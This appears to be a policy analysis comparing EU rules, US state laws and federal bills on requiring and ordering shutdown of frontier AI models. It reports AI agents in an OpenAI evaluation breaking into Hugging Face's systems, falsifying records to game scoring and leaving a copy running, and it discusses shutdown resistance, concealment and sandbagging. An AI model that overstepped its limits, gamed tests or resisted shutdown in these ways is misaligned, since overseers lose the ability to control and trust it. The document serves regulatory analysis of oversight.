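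OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin, who relies on an earlier Euronews report. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control and how well people can monitor new models.

On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about location may be the most important legally, because the Commission's argument for applying the Act to testing depends on an effect on the internal market.

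Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents to the AI Office, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report. But she said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A duty to report incidents by set deadlines can't make companies aware of what their agents are doing.

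In November, Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step, although some headlines in October had said the EU was "investigating" the two companies. Requests for information are a normal way to begin, and four months is not long for a new regulator. But the Commission has so far announced nothing that requires either company to stop, restrict or change a model.

Some campaigners and researchers want faster action. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to back the whole sequence of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about their models.

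Capacity may be the harder problem. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few for the risks involved. The office also depends on access to models that American companies develop under American law. After US export control orders, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, according to The New Indian Express, and an EU official acknowledged that this could happen again.

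## What do US state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws on frontier models that make companies publish safety frameworks, but none of these laws requires a company to be able to shut down its model. The EU's rules for the most capable models don't require this either. California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, the first bill to require AI developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

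### The full shutdown in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of all of the following:

- the training of a covered model
- a covered model controlled by its developer
- all derivatives of the model controlled by its developer

A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The computing threshold was ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, such as the program that turns a model into an agent, and some copies with extra training, known as fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model on a large enough scale, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model.

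The bill would have required the developer to have the shutdown capability in place before training began and to be able to use it "promptly", which the bill didn't define. The duty covered training and internal copies as well as products on sale, so it would have applied to the kind of internal test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn does not cover such tests.

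A developer also has to know where every derivative is to stop them all. Under SB 1047, an auditor could reasonably have questioned whether a company that overlooks a running copy, as OpenAI did in July 2026, was capable of a full shutdown.

The bill left the decision to shut down with the developer. It required each company to write a safety protocol detailing the conditions for a full shutdown, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could order a shutdown directly, but the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction against a company that broke the law. In a serious case, that might have come close to the power to order a shutdown.

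An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from January 2026. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have led to a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. If a developer lacked the shutdown capability but this caused no harm or imminent threat, the Attorney General could still have sought an injunction, but not this penalty.

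### Copies outside the developer's control

The phrase "controlled by a developer" largely determined how the shutdown duty applied to open-weight models. If a company published its weights and someone else ran them on rented chips, the company would not have had to shut down that copy. A duty that covered such copies would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) likewise described a duty to turn off models that firms directly control.

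Under SB 1047, a developer could publish a model's weights without breaking the shutdown duty, but it first had to test what could happen if someone later modified the model, for example by removing its safeguards. It could not release the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. This rule covered derivatives whether or not the developer controlled them.

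This responsibility had limits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), critical harm did not include harm from information that was already public, and developers had much discretion over their safety evaluations.

The bill also imposed a shutdown duty on companies that rent out computing power. It applied to clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach the bill's training threshold in about twelve days at full capacity. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this among the bill's "know your customer" requirements. Operators also had to record customers' identities, payment details and internet addresses, which would help trace a runaway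 agent to the company hosting it.

This duty could have covered some copies that the developer could not stop. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a thief running a few copies of a stolen model might never have triggered the rule. The fines were also small, at up to $50,000 for an operator's first violation and $100,000 for each later one. The rule probably would not have reached a cloud company abroad.

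### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

SB 1047 divided the AI industry and drew criticism from some technology leaders and prominent Democrats, as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a system, applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions whether or not the model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

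Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The bill's co-sponsors thought waiting was the greater risk. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, warned that catastrophic threats could appear quickly and called the veto a dangerous gamble.

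Newsom did not mention the shutdown duty in his veto message, and his objections apply poorly to it. A rule based on how a system is used, like the EU's stop-button rule, would not have covered the OpenAI agents of July 2026, because an internal test is not a high-risk use under such a rule. A rule based on computing power would have been much more likely to cover them.

The complaint about basic functions is also weak for shutdown, because a developer runs trivial and dangerous tasks through the same inference systems, and one control can cover both. OpenAI built Control Room on this principle two years later.

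Newsom's demand for evidence was more reasonable. He vetoed the bill eight months before Palisade published its first results on shutdown resistance. A governor considering the same bill today would have those experiments and a series of real incidents as evidence.

### What SB 53 requires instead

On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, California enacted SB 53. It is much narrower than SB 1047 and relies mostly on transparency. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

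The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains no duty to be able to shut a model down. Each large developer must instead publish a framework that describes its approach to catastrophic risk, and must follow it. Several of the required topics come close to shutdown:

- how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does in response
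- how it protects unreleased weights from theft or unauthorised transfer
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms"

A company could cover all of these with monitoring, security and further training, without mentioning an off switch. A response to a runaway model would normally include some way of stopping the model, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to prove that its method works.

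SB 53 counts a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as a source of catastrophic risk, but only where the risk is that a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Even if a model resisted shutdown in every laboratory test, it would not meet this definition unless its resistance could foreseeably lead to harm on that scale. The EU's Code of Practice is broader because its signatories must always assess loss of control.

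Because companies must follow their frameworks, California can penalise a company that promises in its framework to keep a working shutdown control and then breaks that promise. OpenAI could make Control Room a legal obligation by including it in its framework, without a new law.

But this also gives companies a reason to promise little. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a commitment to stop any model within 35 seconds. Companies may also weaken their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under SB 53, a company could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it explained why.

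### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally rather different from California's SB 53, but amendments brought it close to that law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended version uses California's revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

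The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no shutdown duty and no audit requirement. It requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California's law requires only a description of how the company approaches it. The New York wording might help a regulator who finds a framework too vague. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules and may consider requiring companies to publish or report more, including what happened after an incident. The office could perhaps use such a requirement to learn how long a company took to stop a model, but the act doesn't expressly let it require a faster method.

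From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the act gives the office no express power to switch off a model whose developer hasn't filed. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any money owed. The statement must list the company's main owners and three people officials can contact, but it doesn't have to show that the developer can switch the model off.

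Illinois went further than New York on outside checks. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Companies must file disclosure statements from January 2027 and publish a framework from 2028. Illinois's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries matches the one in New York's amended act, although Levi and colleagues give New York's figure as 100.

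Under an earlier version of the bill, the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company and its auditor could have no financial interest in each other, and the company could not make payment depend on the audit's result. The company would have to show the auditor unredacted documents, but it could require the auditor to read them on its premises and could restrict note-taking. The audit report would cover the audit's methods, any material failures to comply and the company's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) confirms that the law as signed requires the auditor to be independent and to have access to all necessary materials.

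These safeguards are better than those in most voluntary reviews, where the company decides what outsiders may see. But an Illinois auditor will check whether the company has followed the act and its own framework, whereas SB 1047 would have required the auditor to check whether the company could carry out a full shutdown. If the framework describes a stop control, the Illinois auditor can look for evidence that it exists and that staff use it, but a company whose framework leaves shutdown out could pass the audit without a reliable way to stop its model.

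### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that could make such checks easier to obtain. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations, which would assess AI models and systems. It is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a California State Senate press release.

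CIO Dive describes the organisations' job as checking compliance with state law. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a broader role, calling them "super-auditors" that can assess whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. If the committee is right, a developer could ask one of these organisations to test its stop control, even though no state requires such a control.

AI safety groups supported SB 813 and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the same analysis. A voluntary scheme is likely to attract companies that expect to do well, so it will probably reveal less about developers with poor controls. It could still help Illinois, which needs auditors with expertise in frontier models by 2028. DLA Piper reports that Virginia's new law, SB 384, only directs officials to study whether a similar system would be feasible.

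The table compares the measures. "Large developers" are those that meet the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

| Measure | Who it covers | Shutdown duty | Independent audit | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million; some cluster operators | Yes, for both groups | Annual, from 2026 | For developers, 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, where there is harm or an imminent threat | Never; vetoed on 29 September 2024 |
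| California SB 53 | Mainly large developers | None | None | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large developers whose models have a link to New York | None | None | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly large developers | None | Annual, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
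| California SB 813 | Developers that choose to take part | None | Voluntary | None for staying out | 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | None | Sets standards for auditors | No new duty on developers to penalise | Signed September 2026 |

### What a state could enforce

Of the three laws that require frameworks, only SB 53 is in force as of 4 December 2026, and only California's Attorney General can sue for its penalties. The Attorney General can act if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, doesn't report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. SB 53 provides for a fine but not for an injunction, which SB 1047 did include. A company that lost such a case could pay the fine and keep the model running, unless the state used another law to stop it.

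On 20 September, OpenAI's staff reportedly needed two and a half hours to stop a training run by hand. Whether the Attorney General could hold OpenAI to its framework in such a case depends on the framework's wording. If the framework had promised a stop within 30 minutes, the Attorney General could have compared that promise with the records. If it promised only to respond appropriately, OpenAI could argue that stopping the run the same day was appropriate.

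A fine of $1 million would also be a minor expense for a developer that spends more than $100 million training a single model. Damage to its reputation might matter more, especially if the case revealed that it had misled the public about its controls. New York and Illinois can impose fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, but that is less than a third of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first harmful violation on the smallest model it covered.

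## What would the AI Kill Switch Act do?

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut their models down, a duty that the three state laws leave out. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It has not become law.

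Lieu's office published a draft dated 13 July, and the introduced version appears to match it. The official House record gives the bill the same long title as the draft, and a summary of the House bill lists the same thresholds, deadlines and fines. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft predates public news of the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu and Moran cited the break-in when they announced the bill, but they can hardly have drafted it with that case in mind.

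### Which companies and models it covers

H.R. 9917 would cover companies that meet four conditions. Developing the model must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices, even if the company owns its chips and spent less. The company must operate the model or a system that incorporates it, and must offer the model to third parties, for example through a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the model in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

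A partner at the law firm Reed Smith, interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold. The partner reads the bill as aimed at model developers and the companies that build the first systems on top of their models, not at ordinary businesses that use AI. Companies that build on another developer's model could be awkward to regulate, because a company selling a coding agent, for example, can shut down its own product but not the underlying model.

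The revenue test could also leave out new models. California counts all of a company's revenue, whereas H.R. 9917 counts only revenue "from such technology". If each model is a separate technology, a new one has no revenue from the previous year. On that reading, OpenAI would not have been covered for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, because it released the model that September and earned nothing from it in 2025. A model released in January could stay outside the law for almost a year, by which time its developer might have replaced it.

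DHS could instead treat all of a company's large models as one technology. That is probably closer to what the sponsors want, but the bill defines the technology as "an artificial intelligence system", in the singular. Congress could fix this by copying California's wording. DHS might also be able to, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

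Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). This is true of downloaded copies, but the bill would seem to cover a hosted version that earns its developer $500 million a year, even if the developer also publishes the model's weights.

### What a company would have to be able to do

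DHS would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the department. Within 90 days of enactment, it would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference of the model
- end users' access to it
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS identifies as a risk
- shut the model down

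The bill does not explain how the last item differs from the first. SB 1047 defined a full shutdown to include training, but H.R. 9917 does not mention training. A company that stopped all inference could continue pretraining, but its reinforcement learning would also halt, because a model has to produce outputs before it can receive rewards for them.

The bill also does not set a speed for any of these steps or require the control to work against a model that interferes with it. DHS could add both requirements in its rule, but it would have to work quickly. CISA's voluntary standards for shutting down a model are due 180 days after enactment, three months later than the binding rule, so companies might have to build the control before CISA advises them how.

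When DHS writes the rule, it must consider a graduated set of milder measures. A company could slow the model's inference, limit its users or computing power, or disable a single capability before suspending the whole model. In *AI is already too powerful*, Congressman Lieu (2026) presents this as the main improvement on the export control directive that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June. He complains that the government had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected people around the world.

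The draft bill only requires DHS to consider a graduated framework, along with the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. DHS could then issue a rule that contains just the four abilities listed above. This is less than the sponsors claim in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), which says the act would "authorize and establish" such a framework.

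Companies would also have to report a covered incident to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Non-public information in these reports would be exempt from federal and state public records laws, so outsiders might never learn of an incident even if the company reported it properly.

### When DHS could order a shutdown

DHS could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that one of the four kinds of "covered incident" listed in the bill had occurred.

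| Covered incident | What must have happened | Is harm necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| "Sabotage of, or interference with," a lawful shutdown instruction | Something or somebody hindered the instruction | No |
| Unintended conduct with severe results | The model's conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes |
| "Concealment of a capability, intention, or action" | The model hid it from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
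| "A loss-of-control scenario" | The model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering safety restrictions | No |

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming "or other structured testing".

Only one of the four kinds of incident requires harm, so DHS could often step in before anybody was hurt, but an incident must have happened first. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes this as a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The draft uses the words "credible risk" in the passage on graduated measures, but not in the one on orders.

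The difference matters for one of the two cases that Lieu's office says the bill addresses. In June the government acted against Anthropic's models because it thought their guardrails were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks, not because the models had done anything on the list. Under the draft's wording, DHS could not have issued an order in that case. Lieu compares his bill to product recalls, but a regulator can require the recall of a car with a serious defect before anyone crashes.

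The first trigger does not specify who must commit the sabotage, while the third applies only to concealment "by such technology". A court might infer that Congress meant the first to be wider. An employee who blocked a shutdown command, or a hacker who disabled the control, could then set off the emergency power. Most of that breadth is worth keeping, because a disabled off switch is dangerous no matter who disabled it.

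The wording is less clear about smaller shutdowns, such as an engineer ending one agent's run. The first trigger covers an instruction to shut down "a covered technology", and ending one run may not count as shutting down the model behind it. An agent that hindered that command might therefore fall outside the first trigger, although subverting a shutdown mechanism could still count as loss of control.

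The trigger for concealment has a different gap. It would exclude sandbagging, one of the main forms of concealment that researchers worry about, because sandbagging happens during structured testing, which the trigger doesn't cover.

The bill's definition of loss of control may be too broad. It sets no minimum severity, and the bill's examples do not limit it. If an office AI agent pursued a trivial goal that nobody intended, the company might have to report it within 15 days. An order must be proportionate, but the reporting duty has no similar limit. CISA could receive many minor reports, and lawmakers already question whether the agency has enough staff for its existing work. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, calls on Congress to make sure the agency has the staff it needs.

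### Orders, audits and appeals

An order could require any of the four actions in the rule. Anadolu explains that the company would carry out the order on its own servers, and that DHS would have no means of doing so directly. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users and operators where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

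That check is useful, but it comes late. Under H.R. 9917, the first mandatory outside check might take place during an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required an auditor to examine the shutdown capability every year.

A company that objected to an order would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. DHS would have five days to decide, and if it didn't answer by then, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

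The bill gives this right of appeal only to the company that receives the order, not to a hospital or bank that depends on the model. It also sets no expiry date for an order and does not state what a company must show to have one lifted, a serious omission given that an order could close a major service.

### Whether the fines are large enough

DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. By comparison, California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

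The higher figure, $20 million, is about 11% of the daily revenue of a leading developer that takes in $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day. If DHS ordered that developer to shut down a model that brought in half its revenue, obeying would cost it about $89 million a day in lost sales, more than four times the fine. For a company that only just met the $500 million threshold, the same fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. Setting fines as a percentage of turnover, as the EU's AI Act does, would avoid this imbalance.

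In addition to the fine, DHS could refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", presumably including an injunction. A large company would probably take an injunction more seriously than the fine, because ignoring a court order could put it in contempt.

An exception for technical defects may weaken both sanctions. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty reporting form, but a broken off switch is also a technical defect, and the exception applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. A company that could not carry out an order because its off switch had failed might therefore avoid a penalty by repairing the switch four weeks later. Congress could prevent this by excluding emergency orders from the exception.

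### Would it have applied to the Hugging Face break-in?

Applying the bill to the July incident takes four steps:

1. OpenAI would have to be covered for the models involved. It did not sell the research prototype that accounted for most of the activity. It had released GPT-5.6 Sol, but only in 2026, so that model had no revenue from the year before. OpenAI would be covered only if its models counted together as one technology.
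2. A covered incident would have to have occurred. OpenAI's timeline records no resistance to a stop command, and nobody has reported deaths or $100 million in damage. The agents falsified some records, but mostly to fool the test's scoring. Loss of control fits best, since they took over machines and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI could still reply that they were pursuing the intended goal, a good test result, by unintended means.
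3. The incident would have to fall outside structured testing. The agents were taking a cyber evaluation, and HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the law would not apply at all. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires "a controlled environment", which Hugging Face's servers were not. But it does not define "other structured testing", so that phrase might cover the whole episode.
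4. DHS would have to know in time. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, which would have made its report due on 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended.

The break-in would probably have failed the first step, and it is doubtful whether it would have passed the third. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) treats whether the bill would cover such incidents as an open question for the next Congress. Even if the bill had applied, an order issued when OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. It might have helped with the clean-up. OpenAI found another version of the prototype still running on 29 July, and an audit could have found it sooner.

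The events of May are a better argument for such a law. Agents in OpenAI's training runs had reached the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed around then. Training does not clearly count as structured testing. If the bill covered unreleased models and this episode counted as loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 10 June, a month before the attack.

The bill would close most of the gap if it were amended to cover models that a company runs only internally and to limit the testing exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment. Removing the exclusion entirely would be a mistake, because experiments like Palisade's would then produce many covered incidents, and companies would have a reason to test less.

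### Who supports it, and where it stands

Lieu mainly argues that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, and that no federal law guarantees that anyone can stop it. He stresses that the bill would not dictate how companies build their models. Moran also wants AI to keep advancing, and sees human control as a matter of stewardship. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that customers will trust developers who can shut down their agents, so those developers will sell more. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, calls the bill a great step but thinks that the risk of human extinction requires more.

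Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. That suggests the duty on companies is popular, but it is weaker evidence of support for the power to issue orders, the more contested half of the bill. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that such a switch would itself be dangerous.

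By 19 October the bill had twelve cosponsors, including two Republicans, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who is not a cosponsor, has also backed the idea of a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

As of 4 December the bill appears to have had no vote. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. In November, Republicans on that committee announced four bills of their own on AI and cybersecurity, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

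Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress on 3 January 2027. Guthrie also hopes Congress will pass some AI legislation then. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress starts, it lapses and Lieu will have to introduce it again.

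Lieu would then be in a stronger position. Democrats won both chambers in November, and in January he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. Moran will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But the 56 Democratic seats in the Senate fall short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and President Trump, who has called warnings of an AI catastrophe a "hoax", could veto the bill.

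## Which other US federal bills and powers deal with shutting a model down?

H.R. 9917 would make companies build a shutdown control and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Other bills in Congress either include only one of these measures or would stop dangerous models before release. In June 2026, the US government took two leading models out of service using export law, which Congress had not written for chatbots.

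| Measure | Who could decide to stop a model | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Senator Paul blocked fast-track passage on 16 September |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The Secretary of Commerce | In a House committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by banning release in advance | In both houses since September |
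| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Depends on a federal testing programme | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department, for access by foreign nationals | Used against Anthropic for 18 days in June |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody new; companies may show models to the government before release | In force |
| White House Accord | Nobody new; companies promise internal controls | Voluntary; signed on 29 September |

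### Leaving the decision with the company

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, meaning a way to shut it down. The company would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to the Turkish news site Anews.

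Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could affect AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. His objection would be fair if a rule had no clear limit, but a threshold can address it. For example, few medical programs could meet the cost and revenue thresholds in H.R. 9917.

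Paul also wanted Congress to understand the technology better first, and offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because another study could further delay action. By September, Congress already had the shutdown experiments and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in. Congress doesn't need to settle how dangerous superintelligence would be before requiring companies to be able to stop their models.

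Kennedy's approach leaves the shutdown decision to the company, so it would probably have changed nothing on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test run continue. Paul did not raise this weakness.

### An emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), takes almost the opposite approach. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model. But the bill does not list a way to shut the model down among the topics that a company's safety framework must cover. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and could perhaps add a shutdown requirement. Without one, a company might receive an order that it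 had not prepared to carry out.

The emergency power covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Unlike H.R. 9917, the bill has no revenue test for these orders and no exclusion for structured testing. The Secretary could therefore act on a model that its developer has never sold, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, if its training passed the threshold.

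The trigger is harder to meet. The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- the model helps someone to develop or release a weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
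- the model evades the control of its developer or user

The July break-in was a cyberattack that no person directed, but it probably did not threaten $1 billion in damage. Unlike H.R. 9917, the FRONTIER Act would let the government act before an incident, but only if the danger were enormous. If an agent kept defeating stop commands while doing trivial work, H.R. 9917 might justify an order, but the FRONTIER Act probably would not.

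An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary decides that there is no time.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
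3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
4. To continue, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding of the facts. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

Each order must also state the conditions for lifting it, unlike an order under H.R. 9917.

However, the company would have less access to the courts than under H.R. 9917. Until a final order was issued, a court could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The court could set aside a final order as arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

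An order could apply to particular users, purposes or means of access. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by fine-tuning the model slightly and renaming it. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so anyone else who had downloaded the weights could keep running them.

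The maximum fine is $10 million per violation per day, half of what H.R. 9917 allows for defying an order. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. The threat of prison may give executives a stronger reason to comply than a fine they can weigh against lost sales.

The bill would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years to retain a licensed independent verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This is a strength of the bill, because the referral would not depend on the company's management.

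The FRONTIER Act could conflict with H.R. 9917. The Act would make its own emergency power the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to that power. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, a company could argue that a Homeland Security order based on such a risk was unenforceable.

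### The dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The sponsors want a uniform national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office. Federal law would still require companies to have an annual outside audit.

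The three areas do not include a duty to be able to shut a model down, so a state could arguably still pass a requirement like SB 1047's. But it could not make developers hire an auditor to check whether the shutdown worked. That would be odd, because a shutdown duty is much less useful if nobody tests it.

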